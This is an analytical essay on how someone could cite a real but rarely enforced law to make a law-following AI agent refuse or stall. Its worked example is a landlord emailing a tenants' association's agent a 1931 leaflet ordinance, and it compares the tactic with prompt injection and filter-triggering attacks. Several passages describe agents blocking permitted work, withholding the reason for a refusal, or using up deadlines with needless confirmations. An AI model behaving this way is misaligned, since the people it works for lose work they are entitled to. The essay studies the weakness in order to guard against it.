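# Using Obscure or Selectively Chosen Laws to Make Law-Following AI Refuse or Obstruct

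## Law-following AI and laws that are rarely enforced

A law-following AI is an AI system designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Legal scholars proposed the idea because software that does whatever its user wants will break the law when the user wants it to. But every legal system contains laws that officials rarely enforce. Someone who wants to hinder a person or an organisation could find such a law that the target arguably breaks and cite it to the AI systems the target depends on, hoping to make those systems refuse to work. No documented case of this tactic is known. Its plausibility depends on what a law-following AI is supposed to do and on why so many laws stay in force but are rarely enforced.

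### Agents, principals and henchmen

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions such as sending messages, making payments and filing forms. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal, a term from the law governing employees, brokers and others who act for someone else. An agent's refusal to carry out an instruction can do more harm than a chatbot's refusal to answer a question, because it can leave wages unpaid or a permit application unfiled. The potential harm grows as an organisation hands over more of its work to agents.

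*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It calls an agent loyal if the agent consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions, and it argues that agents should be loyal only within the bounds of the law. Human agents already work this way. An employee has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction and cannot escape personal liability by saying the boss ordered it.

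O'Keefe and colleagues fear that the alternative to law-following AI is the "AI henchman", a loyal agent that treats the law purely as a source of risk to its principal. A henchman breaks the law when the gain to its principal outweighs the likely penalty, and otherwise obeys it. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps carefully to the speed limit, because a traffic stop would be far worse than arriving a few minutes later. They expect healthy demand for such agents if nothing stands in the way, since every legal constraint built into an agent makes it less able to advance its principal's goals.

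O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about AI agents in government. A head of state who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, but AI henchmen would not. They also worry about smaller abuses. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a disrespectful prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner loses part of his sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the civil rights statute, the state has immunity, and the medical staff were deceived. Punishment after the fact works badly in such cases, so O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be designed to follow the law.

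### Why law, and how much of it

Developers could instead give their agents ethical constraints of their own choosing, and to some extent they do. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is hard to justify in a society whose members disagree about ethics. They cite Google's Gemini image generator, which produced racially diverse "1943 German soldiers" in early 2024, leading critics to accuse the company of building its employees' politics into the product. Law can more legitimately bind everyone because elected legislatures enact it. People also broadly agree on where to find the law (constitutions, statutes, regulations, court decisions), it tends to be clearer than ethical maxims, and courts can settle disagreements about its meaning.

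Older schemes for law-following machines had programmers translate a short list of rules into code, so the machines could not apply a rule outside that list. Law-following AI relies instead on the ability of language models to read statutes as lawyers do, so it can also apply a statute that somebody has picked out for it. That ability has grown fast. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

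In their 2025 proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues explicitly reject requiring AI systems to obey every law. They are uncertain which laws an agent should have to follow, but they rank the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) well above more niche areas. Laws against murder, for example, matter far more than laws against jaywalking. They would also let an agent sometimes take an action that it judges may be illegal. They think the case for making law-following a legal requirement is strongest where agents exercise government power, and they are unsure when it holds elsewhere.

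O'Keefe and colleagues support the leniency because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply to particular facts, nobody expects perfect compliance from humans, and some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve. They also concede that an agent that rigorously follows an autocracy's laws could become a tool of repression.

An agent built with all these limits might never refuse anything over an obscure licensing rule. But the limits are not yet a specification, because the article leaves which laws to include and how strictly to follow them as open research questions. A developer who likes the general idea could also adopt it without them. OpenAI's written rules for its models, as quoted in the article, required compliance with "applicable laws" in general terms.

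O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one way for an agent to decide whether something is illegal, which is to predict how a court would rule. This is attractive because it ties the agent to a human authority, but it works awkwardly for a law that hardly anyone enforces. If the words of the statute plainly cover the conduct, the agent will predict a ruling of "illegal", even though in all likelihood no prosecutor would ever bring the case.

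A henchman would see that a law had led to no prosecutions in fifty years, put the risk of punishment near zero and carry on. A law-following agent differs because it gives the law weight beyond the odds of punishment. This makes it safer in the hands of a would-be tyrant, but it also gives people a reason to cite old statutes to try to obstruct it.

### Why unenforced laws stay in force

Some of these laws are obsolete. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and repealed the offence only in 2024, long after prosecutions had become rare. Repeal takes up legislative time and some politician has to propose it, while leaving the law alone does most people no harm. American courts rarely accept desuetude, the doctrine that a law may lose its force through long non-enforcement, so an old law generally remains law until a legislature acts.

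Other rules are technical, and people break them without noticing. A website that loads its fonts from Google's servers passes each visitor's IP address to Google. In January 2022 a court in Munich held that a site operator who did this without the visitor's consent had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and awarded the visitor 100 euros. A great many other sites loaded fonts the same way, and hardly any of their owners can have thought of it as a legal question. Data protection authorities had more serious violations to pursue.

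Some broad laws make sense only if officials enforce them selectively. In the United States it is a federal crime to make a materially false statement to the government on a matter within its jurisdiction, under oath or not. The Supreme Court held in *Brogan v. United States* (1998) that this covers even a suspect who answers an investigator's question with a false "no". The Justice Department's policy is not to charge people who merely deny their guilt, but the department could change that policy.

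A few laws are now used mainly to threaten particular people. The Logan Act of 1799 bars American citizens from dealing without authority with foreign governments that are in a dispute with the United States. It has led to two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions, yet politicians regularly accuse their opponents of violating it. The accusation serves its purpose without any prosecution, so the Logan Act is perhaps the closest of these examples to citing an obscure law to make a law-following AI refuse or obstruct.

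The categories overlap, and a law can move from one to another. The Logan Act, for example, is both old and useful. Sometimes a legislature also wants to ban something but doesn't want the ban enforced. US Attorney General Robert Jackson observed in 1940 that some states prohibit gambling "legislatively and protect it administratively".

Laws like these weaken the argument for preferring law to developers' values. An elected legislature passed the adultery statute, but no living New Yorker had voted for that legislature. Courts can settle what a law means only if cases reach them, and a law that nobody enforces produces few cases. The virtues that O'Keefe and colleagues claim for law seem real for laws against murder or fraud, but they are much weaker for obscure laws, which is a further reason to take seriously their preference for core laws over niche ones.

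### The officials who choose

Broad and forgotten laws are tolerable in practice because police, prosecutors and regulators have enforcement discretion, the freedom to leave a violation alone. The classic account is *The Federal Prosecutor* (Jackson, 1940), a speech to the chief federal prosecutors of the United States. Jackson argued that law enforcement is not automatic. The Justice Department would need more than ten times its staff to make even a pretence of reaching every probable violation of federal law, and a police force that strictly enforced the traffic laws would arrest half the driving population on any given morning. Prosecutors therefore have to choose their cases, and Jackson said they should pick those where the offence is most flagrant, the public harm greatest and the proof most certain.

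Jackson concluded that a prosecutor who must choose his cases can also choose his defendants. The law books contain so many different crimes that he has a fair chance of finding at least a technical violation by almost anyone. Instead of discovering a crime and then looking for the person who committed it, he can start by "picking the man and then searching the law books" for an offence. Jackson thought this was the greatest danger of abuse in the prosecutor's power, because people may then be prosecuted for holding the wrong political views or belonging to an unpopular group. He singled out cases about "subversive activities", where prosecutors had no definite standard like those for murder or larceny.

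Jackson offered no formula to prevent this. He thought the citizen's safety depended on the prosecutor's character, including a sense of fair play, humility and human kindness. Hagan Scotten, who spent ten years as a federal prosecutor in New York, argues that following Jackson's speech will do more than departmental rules to produce lawyers who do right, according to a summary in The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026). If Scotten is right, good enforcement judgment may be hard to write down as instructions for an AI.

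The legal scholar William Stuntz put less weight on character and more on the structure of the system. In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, Stuntz (2001) argued that it is closer to the truth to say that punishment drives the law than that the law largely determines who goes to prison, as most debate about criminal law assumes. On this account, the main role of criminal codes is to empower prosecutors, whom he called the system's "real lawmakers". American codes cover more conduct than most people would expect, and they often cover the same conduct several times over, so a single incident can support a dozen or more charges. Legislators are under much less pressure to draft new offences narrowly because they can trust prosecutors to ignore the silly cases.

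Jackson and Stuntz disagree about the remedy, but they agree that the written law is much broader than the law officials apply. Stuntz warned that anyone who reads criminal codes to learn what conduct leads to prison "will be seriously misled". A law-following AI that works from the text of statutes would be misled in the same way, because the text alone does not show which provisions prosecutors use every week and which they have ignored for a century.

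### When compliance becomes automatic

More than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields discussed the law-following AI proposal at a Cambridge workshop in August 2025, and this gap was among their concerns. The 2026 proceedings, which summarise the discussions without claiming a consensus, treat law-following AI as a form of automated compliance, in which the agent complies on its own before any official has looked at the matter. This is efficient when regulators cannot monitor millions of AI systems. It also comes close to perfect enforcement, in which every violation meets a response, and people tend to resent that even for laws they support. Lawfare's edition of the proceedings cites the example of Zurich, which scrapped a speed camera that had issued millions in fines.

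Data protection offers a closer parallel. Researchers have examined what would happen if the internet moved from selective enforcement of the GDPR to comprehensive automated monitoring. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues write that such a shift "could make rarely enforced rules bite", even where legislators never intended them to be applied so aggressively. One of the studies they cite, by Jakob Merane and Alexander Stremitzer, concerns the Google Fonts dispute. After the Munich ruling, website owners in Germany and Austria received large numbers of payment demands. The rule had not changed, but finding and accusing violators had become cheap, and private claimants did it without waiting for a regulator.

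That episode involved people demanding money, not an AI agent refusing to act, so it supports the point about law-following AI only by analogy. In the system Jackson described, an official may decide that a violation isn't worth pursuing. An AI agent that refuses at the moment of action removes that decision unless its designers replace it.

The proceedings conclude that agents should probably not obey perfectly, at least for many laws, and then discuss whether an agent should interpret a law by its words (textualism) or by its aims (purposivism). The choice would matter for some rarely enforced laws. A purposivist agent might well decide that the false-statements statute was never meant for a frightened suspect who says "no". But either approach would lead an agent to apply New York's adultery law as written, because its drafters meant exactly what they wrote. To treat that law as prosecutors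 did, an agent would need to know how seldom it was enforced and be allowed to take that into account.

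## When citing a law becomes an attack

Most people who tell an AI system that a task is illegal are not attacking anyone. They may be worried about the law, and they may be right, so a useful definition of the tactic has to exclude them.

Suppose a tenants' union uses an AI agent to send its meeting notices and letters. A landlord the union is fighting writes to the agent that the union is operating illegally, because state law requires any association that collects dues to file a yearly report and the union has never filed one. The law exists, and the union has never filed. But the penalty is a fifty-dollar fee, the state almost never collects it from groups this small, and the landlord has said nothing about the dozen other groups in town that don't file. He wants the letters to stop before a rent hearing next month.

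### Four conditions

Four things together make the landlord's message an attack:

1. The law is real and arguably applies to what the target is doing.
2. Officials rarely enforce the law against such conduct.
3. The citing party raises the law against this target and not against others who do the same thing.
4. The citing party's aim is to hinder the target, not to secure what the law protects.

Existing law doesn't seem to have a name for this combination. Removing the conditions one at a time shows how much the definition depends on each.

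If the landlord had invented the reporting law, the agent could catch the lie by looking up the law, but a real law passes that check. The word "arguably" is there because it is often unclear exactly which cases a real law covers. The union might say that a loose group of neighbours isn't an "association" under the statute, and a lawyer could take either side. The landlord only needs a credible argument that the law applies, even if that argument would ultimately lose.

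Rare enforcement is the least clearly necessary condition. A hostile person can do plenty of harm with a routinely enforced law, as people who abuse copyright takedown notices do. But suppose the landlord had truthfully reported that the union's treasurer was using the agent to embezzle money. Prosecutors would probably act on that whoever reported it, so the agent's refusal would give the landlord little that he couldn't get from the police. When the agent refuses because of the reporting law, he gains a great deal, because the officials in charge would have left the union alone. So rare enforcement distinguishes this tactic from other hostile uses of law, although it doesn't help much in judging whether a given use is hostile.

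Citing a law singles out a target only if it is done selectively. A campaigner who wrote to the AI agents of every non-filing group in the state might be a serious nuisance, but the union couldn't say that anyone had singled it out. There would also be no attacker if the agent found the law by itself, as *Law-Following AI* expects capable agents to do, and applied it to everyone. But selectivity alone proves little, because anyone who complains has to start with somebody, and people mostly notice violations close to them. A careful attacker could also hide the real target by writing to two or three decoys.

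Whether citing a law is an attack depends mostly on the sender's aim. If the union's volunteer accountant sent the agent the landlord's message word for word, she too would be citing a real and rarely enforced law against one group only, but she would want the union to file its report and stay out of trouble. Her message would be a good-faith warning, yet an agent that sees only the text could not tell it from the landlord's attack. This is a problem for any defence that depends on the AI recognising an attack.

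The tactic also differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an invisible command on a web page to cancel a payment. Prompt injection succeeds when the AI treats the attacker's text as an order. The landlord can cite the law openly because he is relying on the agent to obey the law, as its designers intended.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes a closer case, in which adversarial text triggers an AI system's safety filter and makes it block legitimate requests. In those attacks the filter is wrong, and users can find the planted text in files on their own machines and delete it, whereas the landlord's message cites a real statute. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives some reason to think the message could work, since the models it tested mostly declined to help people get around rules even when the rules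 were unjust.

A lawsuit without merit doesn't meet the first condition, but it can hinder people in a similar way. In 2017 the director of the Zionist Advocacy Center sued the British charity Christian Aid in the United States, accusing it of providing material aid to Hamas. The courts dismissed the case, but Christian Aid had spent £700,000 defending itself. Unlike Christian Aid, the tenants' union can't count on a court to clear it, because it probably did break the law.

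### The history of "lawfare"

People who object to hostile uses of law often call them lawfare. The anthropologist John Comaroff used the word in 2001 for efforts to conquer and control indigenous peoples by legal means. The military sense comes from Charles Dunlap, then a colonel in the US Air Force, whose essay *Law and Military Interventions* (2001) defined lawfare as "the use of law as a weapon of war".

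That definition is neutral, but in the essay Dunlap complained that America's opponents increasingly practised "a cynical manipulation of the rule of law". He cited press reports that the Taliban had parked a tank and two anti-aircraft guns in front of an aid agency's office. If American aircraft held back, the guns were safe, and if they attacked, the Taliban could publicise the damage. In The Washington Times (2007), Dunlap recalled that he had been expressing concern about how those opponents used and abused international law.

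By 2010 the emphasis had changed. In *Does Lawfare Need an Apologia?*, Dunlap wrote that the term "was always intended to be ideologically neutral", since lawfare, like any weapon, can serve good or bad purposes. His examples were American successes. Before its operations in Afghanistan in 2001, the United States bought exclusive rights to some commercial satellite images, which kept them from its enemies without military action. Sanctions had cut off Iraq's supply of new aircraft and spare parts so thoroughly that no Iraqi plane took off to oppose the 2003 invasion.

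Dunlap's original complaint fits the AI tactic better than his later neutral version does. The Duck of Minerva blog post *Posner, Dunlap and Lawfare* reads him as writing about fighters who exploit the expectation that their enemy will obey the law. The guns outside the aid agency were safer only because the Taliban expected American pilots to obey the laws of war. Similarly, the landlord's message works only on an agent that takes the law seriously, and an AI henchman would ignore it.

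Orde Kittrie's book *Lawfare: Law as a Weapon of War* (2016) named this pattern "compliance-leverage" lawfare, in which one side pressures another by exploiting a difference in how far each complies with the law. By then, "lawfare" also covered many actions away from battlefields. In 2011 the Israeli group Shurat HaDin stopped some ships in a Gaza-bound flotilla from leaving Greece by warning several companies the organisers depended on that they could face legal charges. Those companies presumably cared less about the voyage than about staying out of court, so the group didn't have to persuade the organisers themselves. This may be the closest human precedent for citing a law to a target's AI agents, whatever one thinks of the flotilla or the legal claims.

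Today people use the word "lawfare" mostly as an accusation, including against both pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian groups. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called the International Criminal Court an "instrument of lawfare". Critics of such language reply that it discredits weaker parties who have nowhere else to seek accountability.

To accuse someone of lawfare is to say that they are using the law to hurt an opponent. The accusation doesn't establish whether the opponent broke the law or whether the law deserves enforcement. Someone accused of war crimes may well be prosecuted by his enemies and still be guilty. The accusation is more persuasive when it comes with findings. In February 2026 a judge in British Columbia described a defamation suit against two Canadian authors as lawfare, but he also rejected the claim that they had written out of bias or malice, and he awarded them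 their full legal costs.

### Sham litigation

Courts have long had to decide when someone is making a legal claim only to harm an opponent. In American antitrust law, the leading case on this question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). A resort hotel in Palm Springs rented videodiscs to guests, who watched them in their rooms. Columbia and seven other film studios, which licensed films to hotels for showing by cable, sued the hotel's operators for copyright infringement. The studios lost because the appeals court decided that a hotel room is not a "public place". The operators had filed an antitrust counterclaim, alleging that the lawsuit was a sham meant to crush a competitor.

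In *Noerr*, a 1961 case, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that people who petition the government are generally immune from antitrust liability, even if their only purpose is to destroy their competitors. The Court later extended this immunity to lawsuits, with an exception for sham lawsuits.

The 1993 decision set a two-step test for a sham lawsuit. A court first asks whether the suit was objectively baseless, so that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. The court considers motive only if the suit was baseless, and then asks whether the plaintiff was using the legal process itself, rather than its outcome, to interfere with a competitor's business. The studios' suit was not baseless, because another federal appeals court had found infringement in a similar case about private video-screening rooms,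 and a reasonable studio could have hoped to win. The Supreme Court therefore refused to let the hotel's operators collect evidence about the studios' motives.

This test would not treat a claim under a valid but obscure law as a sham. The Court stated that a winning lawsuit is by definition not a sham, and a claim that the union failed to file its report would probably win. Even if the union had a signed admission from the landlord that it acted out of spite, a court applying the test would not consider it.

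Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the definition of a sham was too narrow. He thought a suit might also be a sham if the plaintiff had some reason to expect to win, but would not have found it worth the cost without the harm that the legal process alone does to a competitor. The landlord is much closer to this kind of plaintiff, because the landlord would hardly have written to the agent if the only result was that the union filed a form.

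But Stevens's idea depends on lawsuits being expensive. A plaintiff who spends ten years in court to win one dollar shows that he wants something else. An email to an AI agent costs nothing, so sending one shows much less about the sender's motives. Stevens also warned against reading too much into hostility, since "every litigant intends harm to his adversary".

The majority had a good reason to put motive second, because people with sound claims would be afraid to go to court if that right depended on their motives. The immunity probably doesn't cover the landlord, since writing to a tenants' union's software is not petitioning the government. But losing it would not make him liable, because the union would still have to prove an antitrust violation and he isn't its competitor. The case is therefore more useful for thinking about abuse than for remedying it.

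### Abuse of process

The tort of abuse of process puts more weight on purpose. Hynard and Lerch (2021) trace it to *Grainger v Hill*, an 1838 English case. Grainger's creditors took out a writ meant to make him repay a debt, and used it to extort his ship's register. They had no legal right to the register, and he could not go to sea without it. The court held that they had abused the process of law "to effect an object not within the scope of the process".

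It did not matter whether the creditors had reasonable cause to claim the debt. *Brownsell v. Klawitter*, a Wisconsin decision, quotes *Grainger* on this point and the modern American formula from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Under that formula, a person is liable for using a legal process against someone "primarily to accomplish a purpose for which it is not designed". A sound claim is therefore no defence, which makes the tort a closer fit for the landlord's case than the sham test.

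Australian courts have gone furthest in this direction. In *Williams v Spautz* (1992), a man in a dispute with the University of Newcastle over his dismissal brought criminal defamation proceedings against two professors and another man. According to Sterling Law's *Summary Williams v Spautz*, the trial judge found that his predominant purpose was to pressure the university into reinstating him or settling his claim. The High Court stopped the prosecutions permanently and, according to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Williams v Spautz* (1992), held that a court may do this even when the prosecutor has a prima facie case. A test like the American one for shams would have allowed a prosecution with real prospects to go ahead.

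American courts mostly read the tort more narrowly. The leading California case is *Oren Royal Oaks Venture v. Greenberg, Bernhard, Weiss & Karma, Inc* (1986), decided by the state's Supreme Court. Ronald Stanman objected to a 50-lot housing development next to his home and challenged it under the state's environmental review law. The developer alleged that Stanman had offered to drop the case in return for money or one of the lots. The court held that this would not be abuse of process even if true. The tort requires both an ulterior purpose and a wilful act that is improper in the regular conduct of the case, and merely filing or continuing a lawsuit doesn't count as such an act. Otherwise people could use abuse of process to get around the limits on the separate tort of malicious prosecution, which can't be used against anyone who had probable cause to sue.

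A landlord who only cited the law would therefore probably be safe in a California court. He has an even simpler defence almost anywhere. An email to an AI agent is not a legal process, because he has not issued a writ or started a case by sending it.

The question asked in *Grainger* still helps the definition by making the fourth condition more precise. In *Victoria International Container Terminal Limited v Lunt* (2021), the High Court of Australia distinguishes a litigant's immediate purpose from the motive behind it, and repeats an example from *Spautz*. An alderman prosecutes a political opponent on the council for failing to disclose a financial interest, hoping that a conviction will disqualify the opponent from office. This is not an abuse, because the law provides for disqualification after a conviction. It would be an abuse to start the prosecution with no wish to finish it, in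 order to extract an advantage that the law does not provide.

The landlord doesn't meet that standard. He wants the union to stay silent for a month, but the reporting law could get him only a filed report and a fifty-dollar fee.

### Four hard examples

A paint manufacturer stores solvents beside a heater, in breach of a fire rule that inspectors seldom check. A competitor that would be glad to see the business close truthfully reports this to the AI agent that runs the warehouse. Reporting the breach isn't an attack, because the competitor is asking for what the rule is meant to achieve, the removal of a fire risk. This is so even though the rule is rarely enforced, the competitor has raised it against only one company, and it hopes to gain customers.

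The agent should move the solvents even if the person who reported them is malicious, because the solvents are just as dangerous either way. Whether a citation is an attack is a separate question from whether an agent should act on it. The competitor would look much worse if it had written to the company's payroll agent, which can't move the drums but might stop paying the staff.

An activist who revives an old pollution statute against a factory also seems to be using the law legitimately. Campaigners and prosecutors in the United States did something like this around 1970 with the Refuse Act of 1899, which barred dumping refuse in navigable waters without a permit. Reviving a neglected law nearly always looks selective at first, since somebody has to be the first defendant. The deciding factor is that the activist wants clean water and will stop when the factory stops polluting.

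If she offered to stop in return for a payment, she would look more like Stanman as the developer described him. Even that might not be conclusive. Justice Stanley Mosk, in a California Supreme Court concurrence, pointed out that people enforce environmental law for many reasons, including concern for their own property values, and thought it proper for them to bring up money in settlement talks.

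The official's case is harder. In March he tells the AI agent managing a café's permits that the café is violating a neglected ordinance on shop signs. The café's owner is a prominent critic of the mayor. In October the official enforces the ordinance against every other shop in town. Over the whole year he has treated everyone alike, and he might add that he wanted only the fine that the ordinance provides, just as the alderman wanted only the disqualification. But the alderman example comes from cases about litigants, and officials are usually expected to be even-handed in a way that litigants are not. This problem is familiar from prosecutions of political opponents.

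Whether this was an attack depends on why the official started with the critic. If he was working through a published list in alphabetical order, this was not an attack. If he chose the café because there was an election in May, the October enforcement doesn't undo the harm and may be a cover for it. An AI agent deciding what to do in March cannot know what will happen in October. So it makes sense to judge selectivity when the citing party acts, and to treat later enforcement only as evidence of his intent.

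Mixed motives are probably the most common case. A man who lives beside a music venue might cite a forgotten curfew to the venue's booking agent because he wants to sleep and also can't stand the owner. Courts that look at purpose generally ask which motive predominates. According to Estates Gazette's *Land Securities plc and others v Fladgate Fielder (a firm)*, a report of an English case, a party who genuinely wants the legal remedy commits no abuse by also hoping for something else. In *Spautz*, by contrast, Sterling Law records that the prosecutor also wanted to restore his reputation, but this secondary motive did not stop his prosecutions from being an abuse.

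For the neighbour, a practical version of the question is whether he would have complained about an equally loud venue if he liked its owner. The hotel's lawyers proposed a similar test in the videodisc case, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to adopt it for antitrust law. Such a test is hard to apply even in court, with witnesses and letters as evidence. An AI booking agent with only one email would have little evidence, except perhaps how the neighbour responds when the venue offers to turn the music down.

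## How a legal citation could make an AI system refuse or stall

Suppose a tenants' association of sixty households uses an AI agent for its paperwork. The agent lays out leaflets, orders them from a print shop and collects two dollars a month in dues from each household. The next leaflets have to go out before a meeting in ten days. The tenants' landlord searches the city code and finds a 1931 ordinance that forbids anyone to distribute handbills or collect money from residents without a licence from the city clerk. The fine is twenty-five dollars, and the clerk hasn't issued a licence in decades. The landlord emails the ordinance to the association's public address, which the agent monitors, and adds that the association has no licence and must stop.

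This ordinance covers the agent's own tasks, unlike the reporting law in the tenants' union example. An agent that orders the leaflets takes part in the violation, so a law-following agent has more reason to stop.

The email works only if five things happen. It must reach the agent, and the agent must believe it. The agent must then judge that the ordinance applies and that breaking it is serious enough to matter. Finally, the agent must respond in a way that hurts the association, by refusing, delaying, referring the matter to a human or reporting it.

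### Reaching the agent

Getting the citation to the agent is probably the easiest part, because an agent that handles an organisation's correspondence has to read what strangers send. Companies already offer agents that could do this job. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", agents that run all the time and work across whatever apps their users connect. If one of those apps is the association's inbox, the landlord's email can reach the agent before any human has read it.

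The email's effect on the agent depends on how the agent treats text from outsiders. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules rank highest and nobody can override them, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then from the developer who builds an app on the model, then from the user. Text from anyone else, including quotations, attachments and tool outputs, has no authority by default. The model must treat any instruction in such text, like the landlord's "you must stop", as information rather than a command. If the treasurer pastes his email into her own message without quotation marks, the model should still try to work out which words are his.

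Text that the user wants the model to act on is an exception. If the treasurer has told the agent to deal with legal notices as they come in, the landlord's email has some of her authority.

These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on 29 October 2026, which groups the guidance under five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes an updated chain of command for settling conflicts between instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an older one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list smaller updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but no change to the rule on obeying law. So the older wording is probably still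 a fair guide, though particular sentences may have changed.

All such documents describe what a company is aiming for. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but Anthropic concedes there that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI makes a similar admission about its own models. Only experiments can show how real models respond to a message like the landlord's.

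### Accepting the citation as true

A rule against obeying outsiders' instructions doesn't settle how a model should treat outsiders' claims, such as "The city code requires a licence for this." The model is free to disbelieve them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model is sorting blog comments into spam and everything else, and a comment promoting a digital coin says that it is definitely not spam. The model should mark it as spam anyway. The model can judge that comment from its text alone, but to check the landlord's claim, the agent has to look in the city code, where it finds the ordinance, and in the association's files, where it finds no licence, so an honest check makes his email more convincing.

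Another rule in the Spec looks more helpful. A model should not let lower-ranking text, including moral and logical arguments, influence its reading of higher-ranking rules. OpenAI seems to have written this mainly to stop people from arguing a model out of its limits, but the wording also covers arguing a model into one. A model that followed the rule would ignore the landlord's reasoning and work out for itself what the ordinance means. That would protect the association from a misleading argument, but much less from a selectively chosen ordinance, because the model would still be considering only the law the landlord picked.

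Developers would do more harm than good if they went further and made agents disregard every legal claim from an outsider. People outside an organisation are often the first to know that it is breaking the law. A resident might write to say that the leaflet prints her home address without her consent, and the agent ought to take that seriously.

### Judging that the ordinance applies

Before an AI system can follow the law, someone has to decide which laws it should follow and how. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) sets out several of these decisions, and four of them affect the landlord's chances: the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation and the level of assurance.

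Jurisdiction determines whose law applies. The system could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is, and the location of the people it affects may matter too. The association distributes its leaflets in the city, so most of these tests would probably lead to the city code. But the print shop might be in the next county and the servers in another state. If the agent followed the law of every place with some connection to the task, the landlord would have several more codes to search.

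The areas of law matter because a developer may not include all of them. Kolt and colleagues give agency, tort and property law as examples of private law, and criminal, constitutional and international law as examples of public law. A developer who adopted only those areas might leave out municipal licensing. Even if the developer includes licensing, constitutional law could help the association. American courts have been striking down licensing rules for leaflets on free speech grounds since the 1930s, so half of the ordinance is probably void and the city may never have repealed it. The landlord would be unlikely to mention this. He could more easily mislead an agent that knew the city code but not the constitutional cases than one that knew neither.

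The dues are harder to defend, and whether they are legal depends on how the ordinance is interpreted. Read literally, it forbids them, because it bans collecting money from residents without a licence. But the council of 1931 presumably wanted to stop door-to-door swindlers, not an association collecting dues from its own members.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that a law-following AI can take this way out. She argues that an agent must already be using moral or social reasoning if it can tell the spirit of a law from its letter, so following the spirit brings back the problem of giving AI systems good values, which law was supposed to avoid. An agent that follows only the letter may look for the nearest thing that satisfies the words while defeating their purpose. The association's agent might rename the dues "gifts", for example, if the ordinance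 didn't cover gifts. Her objection is partly right, but judges routinely ask what a city council was trying to prevent, and that takes much less moral judgment than deciding what is good in general.

The developer's most important choice may be how sure to be that the agent complies with the law. A high probability might be enough, or the developer might want a formal guarantee. A stricter standard lets the landlord stop the agent with a weaker citation. If the agent must be certain of breaking no law, even a 5% chance that the ordinance covers dues is enough to stop it.

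He also benefits from an approach that Kolt and colleagues describe, in which an AI system obeys the rules that would apply if it were human, whether or not they legally apply to AI. The agent then can't dismiss the ordinance as binding only persons.

### Judging that it matters

An agent might conclude that the association is breaking the ordinance and carry on anyway, which O'Keefe and colleagues would sometimes allow. An agent that weighed how serious a violation was would be harder to obstruct.

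OpenAI's rule is less explicit. It requires models to operate within "applicable legal constraints", which may depend on where the developer and user are, but it doesn't list the laws or make an exception for neglected ones. App developers and users can't switch the rule off. A separate root rule requires models to refuse to facilitate "illicit behavior". Its examples involve building a bomb and shooting someone, and a sensible model would see that a leaflet about a tenants' meeting is far less serious than either. But the rule has no exception for minor violations.

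The landlord's email can also change how the agent interprets the treasurer's next message. On Monday she asks for two hundred leaflets, unaware of the ordinance. On Tuesday the agent tells her about it, and she replies that this is ridiculous and tells it to print them anyway. Under the Spec, a model should assume good intentions when a user's intent is unclear, but it should refuse when the user indicates illicit intent, even if it would have given the same help in another context. Her reply could count as indicating illicit intent, even though she is asking for the same leaflets and only her knowledge of the law has changed.

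### Refusing, stalling, asking and reporting

Outright refusal may not be the best result for the landlord, because the treasurer would notice it and could take the file to a copy shop. A refusal does more harm if she doesn't learn the reason for it. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage of Anthropic's document under which Claude need not share its reasons for declining all or part of a task if it deems this prudent. This could hurt the treasurer, since she might never find out that the landlord had written. When Claude does help, it should do its best or make clear where it is falling short, and it should not quietly hand over worse work. That rule protects her from discovering only at the meeting that half the leaflets never went out.

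When a user asks for forbidden help towards a legitimate goal, OpenAI wants the model to decline that help and suggest an alternative. Here, the alternative is to apply for a licence. The agent could draft the application within a minute, but the clerk's office has not handled one for decades, and finding out who is supposed to sign it may take weeks.

Delay may therefore suit the landlord better than refusal. The Spec tells models to be careful with actions that are hard to undo, such as spending money or sending email, and to ask before a costly step if unsure what the user wants. Ordering leaflets is such a step. If the treasurer is a volunteer who checks her messages on Sundays, a request for confirmation could use up most of the ten days. The Spec also requires every grant of autonomy to include a timer, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. If the timer expires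 while the agent is waiting for an answer, it could lose permission to do anything else.

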